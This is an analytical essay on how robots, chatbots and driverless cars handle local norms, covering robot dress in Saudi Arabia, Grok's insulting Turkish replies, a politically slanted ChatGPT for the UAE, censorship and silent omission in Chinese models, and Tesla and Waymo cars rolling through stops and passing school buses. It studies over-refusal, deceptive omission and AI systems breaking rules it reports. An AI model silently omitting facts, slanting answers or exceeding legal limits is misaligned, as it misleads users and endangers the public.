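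Metri said that Muhammad's hand had moved as hands do when people talk, and had lightly touched her jacket because she was standing too close. He added that nobody in the region thought it was bad, "because they know it's a robot". He may be right that it was an accident. But QSS can't easily hold both that Sara must cover up because it is a girl and that nobody should mind what Muhammad touches because it is a robot. If people see Muhammad as enough of a man to need a man's clothes, some will also expect it to keep the distance from women that a man would.

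The company has since paid more attention to local norms. In *QSS partners with Humanoid to advance robotics in Saudi Arabia* (Demaitre, 2025), Metri says that humanoids must "feel native" to their surroundings. He lists gestures, social cues and how close to stand among the things that QSS adapts for Saudi Arabia, but he does not list clothes.

Most news about newer machines doesn't mention clothes either. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia accelerates in global race to scale humanoid robotics* (2026) names a third QSS humanoid, Saud, alongside Sara and Muhammad. QSS and the British company Humanoid plan to deploy up to 10,000 humanoids in the kingdom over five years, and Joudah (2026), in *Saudi push gathers pace as global humanoid robot sales total 7,000*, describes a market of mainly businesses and government. The first machine on show at the two companies' Riyadh showroom was HMND 01 Alpha, a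 wheeled industrial robot.

### The abaya rule for American servicewomen

After the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders required servicewomen stationed in Saudi Arabia to wear an abaya and headscarf whenever they left base. The women also had to ride in the back seat of cars and have a man with them. Officials said the rules made women less likely to be harassed or attacked, according to CBS News.

In December 2001 Lieutenant Colonel Martha McSally, the Air Force's highest-ranking female fighter pilot, sued the defence secretary, arguing that the rule discriminated against women and violated her freedom of religion and speech. She said in Christianity Today's *Out of Uniform* that, as a Christian, she found it deeply offensive to have to wear the clothing of another religion.

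A month later General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, changed the rule, which affected roughly 1,000 women. HeraldNet's *U.S. lifts wraps on military women in Saudi Arabia* (2002) reports that the abaya was now "not mandatory" but "strongly encouraged". His command denied that the lawsuit had prompted the change. Some women said their commanders still ordered them to wear it, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Saudis Want U.S. Women to Wear Islamic Dress*.

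A judge refused to dismiss McSally's case, but Congress settled the matter first. In May 2002, the U.S. House of Representatives passed *H. R. 4714*, which barred anyone from "formally or informally" compelling a servicewoman to wear an abaya in Saudi Arabia. The bill also barred the military from buying abayas for regular issue and required it to tell those posted there about the ban, orally and in writing. The bill still let a commander require one where a mission depended on it. In June, the Senate voted to ban encouraging servicewomen to wear abayas as well as compelling them. According to The Rutherford Institute's *Rutherford Institute Wins Final Legislative Victory*, an account by McSally's lawyers, the final version became law on 2 December as part of the annual defence act and prohibits the military from requiring or formally urging servicewomen to wear the abaya.

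Saudi Arabia had not asked for the rule, and the Feminist Majority Foundation noted at the time that the Saudi government had never stated a policy requiring American servicewomen to wear the abaya. But when Franks relaxed the rule, a Saudi military official told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the change violated Saudi sovereignty and Islamic law, and that the Americans should have consulted the kingdom first. The Saudi religious police announced they would not allow the women in public without abayas.

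### What carries over to a machine

McSally's case applies to robots only where it concerns the organisation that made the rule. Her own claims do not apply, because a robot has no religion to offend and no right to equal treatment.

The American commanders had made the abaya compulsory because they guessed that their hosts wanted it. A company that puts a headscarf on its robot before anyone asks is also guessing, and it can't claim that local people required it. It should ask before the robot arrives, because the decision is hard to reverse. Saudi officials had never requested the abaya, but they took its removal as an affront. Taking a headscarf off a robot that has worn one for two years would probably cause more offence than never putting one on.

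Congress banned encouraging the abaya as well as requiring it, presumably because a general's advice is hard to refuse. A robot's default clothing can work like the phrase "strongly encouraged," without anyone giving an order. A manufacturer may let each customer choose the robot's clothes but ship every machine in an abaya. Many customers will leave it on, especially if removing it looks like a statement.

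One of McSally's lawyers, quoted by Chandler, said the rule signaled to the Saudi hosts, and more importantly to American servicemen, that treating women as second-class was acceptable. Likewise, a robotics company's employees, both women and men, will notice how it dresses a robot built to look like a woman.

The safety argument for covering is weaker for robots, because an uncovered robot risks only damage, not the harassment that an uncovered woman risked. The risk may instead fall on the human receptionist at the next desk, who has to deal with visitors angry about the robot.

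### Four options and what each communicates

An organisation that wants to use a humanoid robot where women's dress is contested can dress it according to the local norm, exempt it, give it no gender, or keep it out of the country. The table shows how people would probably interpret each choice, inferred from reactions to Sophia, Sara and the abaya rule rather than from survey results.

| Option | Women bound by the norm | Defenders of the norm | Critics of the norm |
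|---|---|---|---|
| Dress the robot by the norm | Anything shaped like a woman must cover up. Women who value the dress may be pleased to see it on something modern. | The company respects local values. | The company is helping to keep the norm in place. |
| Exempt it | A machine is free to do what they are not. | The company ignores the norm, or the norm never covered machines. | The robot is a useful provocation, or publicity that hides a lack of reform. |
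| Give it no gender | Their clothes are not the company's business. | The company is not challenging them. | The company has avoided the issue. |
| Do not deploy it | Very little, unless the company gives its reasons. | Foreigners disapprove of the country. | The company has acted on principle, or made an empty gesture. |

Dressing the robot is easiest to defend when the clothes are a costume. If Sara's abaya displays national heritage, as in the robot's own answer, it serves a different purpose from a modesty rule, and a test based on the norm's purpose does not require it. QSS could then dress Sara one day in the embroidered regional clothes that Hussain describes and another day in a hotel uniform without a headscarf. A company that would never allow the uniform is following the modesty rule, even if it cites heritage. Because the clothes are removable, the company can at least change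 them as custom changes. A Japanese company now sells a clothing range designed to help humanoid robots fit in among people, according to Emarat Al Youm's *أزياء يابانية مصممة خصيصاً للروبوتات* (2026).

Exempting a robot with a woman's face from dress rules is the riskiest choice where the law still punishes women for breaking them, as the reaction to Sophia shows. The risk falls as the law loosens, because a bareheaded robot at a hotel's front desk has no special privilege if the women working beside it may also go bareheaded.

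How people receive a robot also depends on the role its owner accepts for it. Shaikh objected to Sophia's citizenship rather than its bare head. Hanson could have declined the citizenship and still shown Sophia in Riyadh. That would have removed Shaikh's grievance and left only the jokes about clothes.

Giving a robot no gender avoids most of the dress problem. The nearest example in Riyadh is HMND 01 Alpha, which *Saudi humanoid robots debut in Riyadh showroom* (Marshad, 2025) introduces as an industrial humanoid. Nobody needs to know whether a machine that moves goods is a man or a woman. Avoiding gender is harder once a robot talks, because Arabic has different words for "you" for men and women. Visitors have to pick one, and the robot's voice will influence their choice. If they settle on the masculine, a company that replaces female receptionists with such robots will have avoided the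 dress problem by taking women out of the job.

Staying out of Saudi Arabia lets a company avoid complicity but does little for Saudi women, who also lose any benefit the robot might have brought them. It makes most sense when the main purpose of the visit is publicity for the government. When the robot would do ordinary work, staying out mostly leaves the decision about how to dress a robot to another company, possibly a local one that decides as Sara's makers did.

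None of the four options is neutral, because each would please some of these people and annoy others. But some convey less about women than others. A warehouse robot without a face conveys almost nothing, so leaving gender out is the best choice for work that needs no humanlike body. If a company has a good reason to build a robot that looks like a woman, it should not dress the robot more strictly than women doing the same job have to dress. It should also ask those women what they prefer, in private and before the robot arrives. Some may prefer that it not look like a woman at all.

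## Contested speech norms: chatbots under different governments

Speech is the hardest domain for local norms because when a chatbot leaves out a fact to suit a government, its user usually can't tell that anything is missing. People who meet the Saudi robot Sara can see its headscarf and form an opinion about it. A robot's clothes may please or offend them, but don't hide anything they need to know.

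A rule about what people may say can be a law enforced by courts and penalties, a custom such as not discussing sex with older relatives, or only a government's wish, which an official mentions to a company during talks about something else. The resulting silence is the same in each case, but the company's reasons to comply are very different. A company that breaks a law may lose access to the country and put its local staff in danger. One that ignores a custom may show disrespect for something people sincerely care about, which is Valentini's ground for following norms. Ignoring a government's wish does not by itself create that danger or show that disrespect.

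The same chatbot may answer an official who wants a subject kept quiet, a journalist who writes about it, and a teenager who has never heard anyone discuss it. Most speech norms concern what people say in front of others, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private, more like a visit to a doctor. People who would never mention a subject at dinner may want their doctor to be frank about it.

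Some speech norms are easy for a chatbot to follow, such as addressing German customers with the formal "Sie", because following them deprives nobody of information. The difficult norms are those that govern which facts and opinions people may hear.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it answered some questions in Turkish with insults and profanity. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* attributes this to a temporary change in Grok's filters that lifted restrictions on politically sensitive topics.

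On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked about 50 of the posts. The authorities said that Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Such insults are crimes under Turkish law, punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The Independent reports that prosecutors had applied for the order under the country's internet law, citing a threat to public order.

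Grok cannot be imprisoned, and it is hard to say who insulted the president, because a user asked the question, engineers loosened the filters, and a company published the reply. The court blocked the posts, so it did not have to decide who was responsible.

Critics told Reuters that the authorities often use the law to stifle dissent, while the government calls it necessary to protect the dignity of the president's office. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes other restrictions on speech. In June the authorities had blocked the website of Kaos GL, the country's leading LGBTQ+ platform. They had also investigated dozens of journalists under a separate law against disinformation, most often over reports about an earthquake or alleged corruption.

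Turkish readers lost little when they could no longer see Grok swear at their president. They would lose much more if xAI trained Grok to avoid anything that might annoy a Turkish prosecutor, because it would then also avoid discussing corruption. A court order lists particular posts and lawyers can challenge it, but when a company trains a model to be cautious in advance, there is no list of what the model leaves out.

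According to bianet, X deleted some of the posts and blocked others only in Turkey. Blocking a post in Turkey limits the court's decision to that country, while deleting it applies the decision to readers everywhere. X may also have had its own reasons for deleting some posts, since Grok was being criticized that week for praising Hitler.

*Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported on 11 September that a second court order covered Grok's whole account and cited national security. X had not enforced the order at the time. A company can also leave a country whose demands it finds unacceptable. Spotify, which Turkish officials accused of hosting playlists that insulted religious values, told The Times that it was considering leaving Turkey.

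### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, OpenAI began OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build up AI at home. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said one of the big questions was how much OpenAI would customise ChatGPT for those governments.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 6 February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI group whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. People familiar with the project said the chatbot would suit the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the UAE government to use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

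OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates. That version would leave out content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users when it did so. The government version might also follow government preferences that are not law.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's policy on localisation, or adapting a product to a country. Localisation may affect the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, it will tell users in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds. The only pilot the company named was a version of ChatGPT that uses the local curriculum for students in Estonia.

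Since then OpenAI's business in the Emirates has grown. On 2 November 2026 it signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations, covering government, investment and energy (Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026). One is a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026), the government project helps officials check applications against regulations, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule. A senior official told Essaid that the partnership had begun early in the year (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026).

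The announcement does not mention a version of ChatGPT that follows a political line. The main evidence for such a version remains the February report, which described a project whose details were still under discussion.

A government may reasonably want its staff's chatbot to present its policies as its press office does. The case is different if the same version reaches schools, because pupils would take its answers as general knowledge and may not know that a government asked for a slant.

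Such a slant may also be hard to maintain. Albergotti points out that a model's answers are somewhat unpredictable, that users can trick it into ignoring restrictions, and that people in strict countries can switch to open models running on their own devices. But many users won't try either workaround, especially if they don't know that their chatbot leaves things out.

### Humain Chat and China's rules

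Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched the chatbot Humain Chat in August 2025. It runs on ALLAM, a Saudi language model built mainly for Arabic. Humain promoted the chatbot's command of Arabic dialects and its familiarity with Islamic culture and values. The company used compliance with local norms as a selling point, as QSS does with its robots, so no court had to demand it.

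Much of this is harmless custom. A chatbot that knows the right greeting for Ramadan, or doesn't suggest wine with dinner, is more useful to most Saudis. But because the state owns the company, customs, laws and official wishes all reach the user in one product. If Humain Chat avoids a question about the royal family, the user can't tell whether the reason is custom, law or an official wish.

In China the state prescribes values directly. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms the country's image. These rules are law, but they are vague enough that companies have to guess what officials will accept.

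In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set minimum test scores for these requirements. Each company had to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The company also had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and customs, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those.

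The second requirement stops companies from avoiding risk by refusing all political questions. The model must still give answers that officials will accept, so companies have a reason to prefer selective answers to open refusals.

### What the developers have written down

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The version discussed here was published on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI updated it in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change on local law or localisation. In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, a longer document about the character and judgment it wants its models to have.

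| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Local law | Legal compliance is the one exception to the rule that localisation may not override the Spec's binding principles. | The rule of law is one of many values that Claude should weigh, along with political and religious freedom. |
| Local custom | Localisation may change language and tone. | Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and act in ways that people with very different views could accept. |
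| Contested topics | The model should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive. | Claude should give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself where informed people disagree, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. |
| Withheld information | ChatGPT should state what type of information is missing and why. | Claude should tell users what it can't help with, "even if not why". |

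OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a contested topic "is itself a form of agenda", because it endorses the status quo. Its example is a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them. The Spec rejects both a reply that the subject is beyond the model's scope and a cheerful account of the square's monuments and national celebrations. Even if every sentence in that account were true, it would mislead someone who didn't know about the massacre.

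OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and its rule about sensitive topics is a "guideline", the lowest level. The promise about localisation protects only principles above that level, so a localised ChatGPT could decline to discuss a sensitive subject even where no law required it. The rule against lying is at a higher level, and it covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A localised ChatGPT should therefore not leave out the massacre and describe the monuments instead, unless a law requires it.

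A larger gap is that OpenAI makes its promises about localisation and notices only for products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages companies that build on its models, and organisations that run ChatGPT for their members, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. The Spec includes an example in which a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know this. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but this commitment doesn't cover a government's instructions.

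A version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government could fall into this gap. OpenAI would still prohibit manipulation, persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes", as it does in every deployment. A chatbot that praised the monarchy's policies would probably not break these rules, but one that helped identify the monarchy's critics would.

Anthropic asks for a less informative notice than OpenAI does, because Claude must say that it can't help but need not say why. Companies that build products on Claude can't override this requirement, so it protects their users too. Anthropic also considers it dishonest for Claude to present a deliberately weakened answer as a full one, and it counts selective framing meant to mislead as deception. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". But the constitution covers only Anthropic's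 general-access models, so a special version for a government might not be covered either.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### How answers vary with language and country

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished hard censorship, where a model refuses or returns an error, from soft censorship, where it answers but leaves out or plays down something important. They found censorship in models from all three groups. Companies mostly seemed to tailor it to their domestic audience, and the two kinds rarely occurred together.

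A user's language is a poor guide to their location, though. If a model restricts its answers more in Russian, the restriction also affects Russian speakers in Riga and Berlin, where Russian law doesn't apply. A company that wants to comply with a country's law should therefore base its restrictions on the user's location, not the language of the question.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. The Chinese models also showed more signs of censorship than the American models when the questions were in English.

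One answer from a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. This could happen without anyone ordering it. If censors have removed a person from the texts a model learns from, the model may generate false claims about him, so a law that requires only silence can also lead to falsehoods.

Researchers can easily count refusals, but to measure omissions they have to decide what a full answer would contain. Silent omission is therefore harder for outsiders to detect, which is one reason to prefer that a chatbot decline openly.

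### A question about homosexuality

Suppose a young man in a country that punishes gay sex asks a chatbot whether homosexuality is an illness. It isn't, and the World Health Organization removed it from its list of diseases in 1990. A developer could adapt the answer to local rules in four ways.

| Way of adapting | Content of the answer | What the young man learns |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting tone | Homosexuality is not an illness. The wording is restrained, acknowledges that his family may see things differently, and warns him about the law. | The fact he asked for and the risk he faces |
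| Declining openly | The law prevents the company from giving medical information about homosexuality. | That information exists and he has to look for it elsewhere |
| Omitting silently | Many young people worry about sexuality, and it can help to talk to a relative. | Nothing, although he seems to have had an answer |
| Asserting something false | Homosexuality is an illness that doctors can treat. | Something untrue that may harm him |

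No local rule justifies giving the young man the false answer. He might act on it by seeking treatment to change his sexuality, which a sample reply in the Spec links to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. If a government required the false answer, the company should stop offering the service there.

The best argument for silently omitting banned information about homosexuality is that a notice of the omission could get the user into trouble if a relative or a police officer saw his phone. But his own question is already on the screen, so the notice adds little to the danger. Silence leaves his existing beliefs unchanged and gives him no reason to look further. If the chatbot never mentions that anyone accepts homosexuality, it also adds to pluralistic ignorance, in which people who privately accept it wrongly believe that few others do.

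OpenAI ranks refusing to answer as better than a lie of omission, and a lie of omission as better than an outright lie. It wrote this ranking for protecting confidential information, but it also makes sense for contested speech norms.

A chatbot is justified in openly declining to answer when a law forbids the answer, but it should withhold only the part the law forbids. A law against promoting homosexuality, for instance, doesn't obviously cover a medical fact. Albergotti imagines ChatGPT telling people who ask about gay rights that their request violates the law. This could terrify someone who has done nothing illegal, since a ban on promotion restricts what the company may publish and doesn't make it a crime to ask. The chatbot should instead tell them that the law limits what the company can show.

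Even an open refusal can be dangerous, because the young man may need to know what the penalties are or where he can safely get an HIV test. OpenAI promises ChatGPT's users easy access to safety-critical information and also promises to respect local laws. If a country banned advice on HIV for gay men, the company could not keep both promises. It should give the advice and accept that the government may block the service, because a user could die without the advice.

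Where homosexuality is only a matter of custom, the developer should adapt only the chatbot's tone. This is harder if the young man asks whether homosexuality is wrong, since no medical fact settles that. The chatbot can still truthfully tell him that most people around him think it is, if they do, and that many people elsewhere, and perhaps some near him, disagree. In another country, the chatbot could begin with different people's views without contradicting this answer.

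Tone can also carry a judgment. In Arabic, *mithliyya* is a fairly neutral word for homosexuality, while *shudhudh*, which many people use, means deviance. A chatbot that used the second word because it was common locally would be telling the young man that something was wrong with him. A developer can test for this by giving one group the local answer and another the global one, then asking both whether homosexuality is an illness. If the groups' answers differ, the local version has changed the message as well as the tone.

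## When the law and local practice differ: driverless cars

A driverless car that follows the law strictly may surprise the people around it, but it may break the law if it drives as they do. The law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but many Californians slow down, look and roll through, a habit common enough to be called the "California stop". On many freeways, traffic moves faster than the limit. To turn across oncoming traffic, drivers edge into the junction until somebody lets them through.

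Not all of these habits are social norms. Someone who rolls through an empty junction at dawn does it to save time and would do it whatever other people did. Rolling through becomes a norm when the driver behind expects it and honks at anyone who stops fully. How drivers settle who goes first at a junction is closer to a convention.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent out software that let some of its cars make rolling stops. The cars belonged to people testing Full Self-Driving (Beta), a system that drives while the owner supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

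1. The function was on in the car's Full Self-Driving settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), about the speed of a slow jog.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a clear enough view as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

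If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Few human drivers are this careful about when they roll.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, discussed the rolling-stop function with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had it. The recall was a software update that disabled the function without a visit to a garage. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. NHTSA objected that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

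Both could be right about the facts. Fifteen months without a known crash is weak evidence of safety unless we know how many rolling stops the cars made, and Tesla's report gives no number. The fourth and fifth conditions were also met whenever the car's sensors detected nobody nearby, so the car would have rolled even when they missed somebody. A full stop gives the sensors another second or two and a pedestrian time to step back.

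In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software. According to Fortune (2023), the system could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely, and exceed speed limits. The regulator treated these behaviors as defects, although human drivers do the same things daily.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that San Franciscans long knew them as the politest cars on the road. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. One Waymo passenger was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

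Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to run more of them in such a busy city, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Some of the new behaviour was legal. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) mentions creeping into a junction before a blind right turn and nudging into a left turn against oncoming traffic, both of which people see as aggressive but the law allows.

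Ludwick's own example is less clear. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, a human driver goes round it, and Waymos now do the same.

Other incidents are harder to defend. In September 2025 a Waymo in San Bruno made a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it, in front of two police officers. A Waymo in San Francisco changed lanes without signalling. Another began to accelerate when Marc Schreiber, who was crossing on foot, had just passed in front of it. A driver who followed two Waymos through a tunnel saw them change lanes together, and said she had never seen anyone change lanes there. If she was right, those cars drove more aggressively than the locals.

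Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so outsiders can't tell which ones Waymo intended. The new style also can't explain every complaint. A year before Bindley's article, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) described a journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

A San Franciscan named Cossette Drossler told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo do a California stop, or rolling stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Drossler makes rolling stops herself and said, "I only do it if it's safe". She doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. Her position is reasonable, and it explains why the same people may complain about both styles of driving.

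### Stopping for school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In autumn 2025, Waymos repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September, most of the fleet received new software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on to clear the way. The car was applying a courtesy that makes sense towards a city bus, but it broke a law that protects children.

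Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected systems so that staying stopped took priority, and in December it filed a recall. The error came from weighing one rule against another, which is also how a Waymo gets round a delivery truck. Nobody had programmed the cars to copy drivers who ignore school buses.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Five came after Waymo had written to reassure the district about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall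 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 suggests how low that standard can be. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes it in order:

1. A bus stopped to pick up children, with its lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
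2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Meanwhile a fourth car passed.
4. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. If the Waymo had copied the traffic around it, it would have broken the law sooner. The software was right to stop, and a person hundreds of miles away made the mistake. The driver behind the Waymo may have taken its move as a sign that it was safe to go, or may have been about to go anyway.

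In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after the company said it had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

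### Tickets for a car with no driver

When the San Bruno officers pulled over the Waymo that had made the U-turn, its window rolled down and a remote operator apologised through a speaker. The officers could not write a ticket, because California's rules at the time let them cite only a driver.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a driverless car's manufacturer. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers. The manufacturer must send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put people at risk. A manufacturer that doesn't can lose its permit.

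The DMV's memo mentions no fine for the violation itself. The department investigates, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict or revoke its permit if the company can't fix it (The Washington Times, 2026). It can also limit a fleet's size, speed or area, or the weather in which it may operate (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

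Waymo's parking tickets suggest why a permit may work better than a fine. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that the company received 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The rate rose from about 11 tickets a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. Waymo may have had more cars on the road by then, but the fines did not stop the illegal parking.

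The DMV used its stronger powers that November. Waymos had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day later, a Waymo tried to overtake police on the shoulder while they were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. The department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

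Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, although nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. It was still working on a permanent fix in late November. One state's sanction had changed the company's conduct everywhere within days, an effect that a speeding ticket doesn't have on a human driver.

### The case for driving like the locals

On the road, predictability matters because it affects safety. A car that departs from local habits makes other drivers brake suddenly or overtake, and some hit it from behind. If that is more dangerous than breaking the law, the car should do what everyone else does.

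Waymo says it adopted the new style partly to make its cars more predictable. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, it wants them to blend in. But Schreiber, the pedestrian, was used to cautious Waymos, and the assertive one surprised him. Once people have learned how a machine drives, making it drive more like a person can surprise them too.

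Testing the claim about rear-end collisions requires comparing cars that stop fully with cars that roll. Tesla had cars that did both, depending on conditions, but its recall report doesn't mention rear-end collisions. The broader crash data give the claim little support. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Waymos had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. A doctor who treats crash victims attributed the cars' safety partly to their ability to follow rules. A reduction this large would be hard to explain if lawful stops often caused serious collisions, though it doesn't rule out an increase in minor bumps.

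The data also don't show that assertive driving is more dangerous. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in December 2025 and 95% fewer in September 2026, well after its cars began driving more assertively. It had made many other updates in the meantime, so we can't attribute the difference to assertiveness.

Other drivers' behaviour can also show a car what the law requires at that moment. A person who has never heard of a rolling roadblock can see everyone else staying behind the police and do the same. A Waymo that had copied the surrounding traffic would have stayed off the shoulder. Cones and officers' hand signals likewise override the usual rules, and Waymo's second recall in November concerned hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving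 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### The case for the letter of the law

One argument for strict obedience to the law is that every car in a driverless fleet can repeat the same breach. Suppose one rolling stop in ten million injures someone. A driver who makes five a day for 50 years makes about 91,000, and has less than a 1% chance of hurting anybody this way. If each of Tesla's 53,822 cars made five a day, the fleet would injure someone about every 37 days.

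Defenders of rolling stops can answer that 53,822 human drivers with the same habit would injure just as many people. This is correct, and it means that scale alone doesn't make a rolling stop worse. What changes is that one company makes the decision, knowing that someone will almost certainly get hurt. Its cars also share their blind spots. If the software fails to recognise a child on a scooter, it fails at every junction, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. In Austin, Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) found the same pattern in a harmless form. (Shared software also makes repair quick, since Waymo could update its whole fleet against the school-bus error in under two weeks.)

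A second argument is that police can't ticket a machine as they ticket a person. This was true of moving violations in California until July 2026. The argument is now much weaker, because police can issue a notice to the company, and the threat to its permit is serious. But police still have to see the violation, and most rolling stops happen on quiet streets.

The third argument is that a machine needs no allowance for haste or human weakness. People roll through stop signs because they are late or impatient. Police often overlook a few miles an hour above the limit, partly because drivers can't watch the speedometer all the time. A car's software can hold a speed exactly. The passenger or the driver behind may be running late, but a full stop delays them by only a few seconds.

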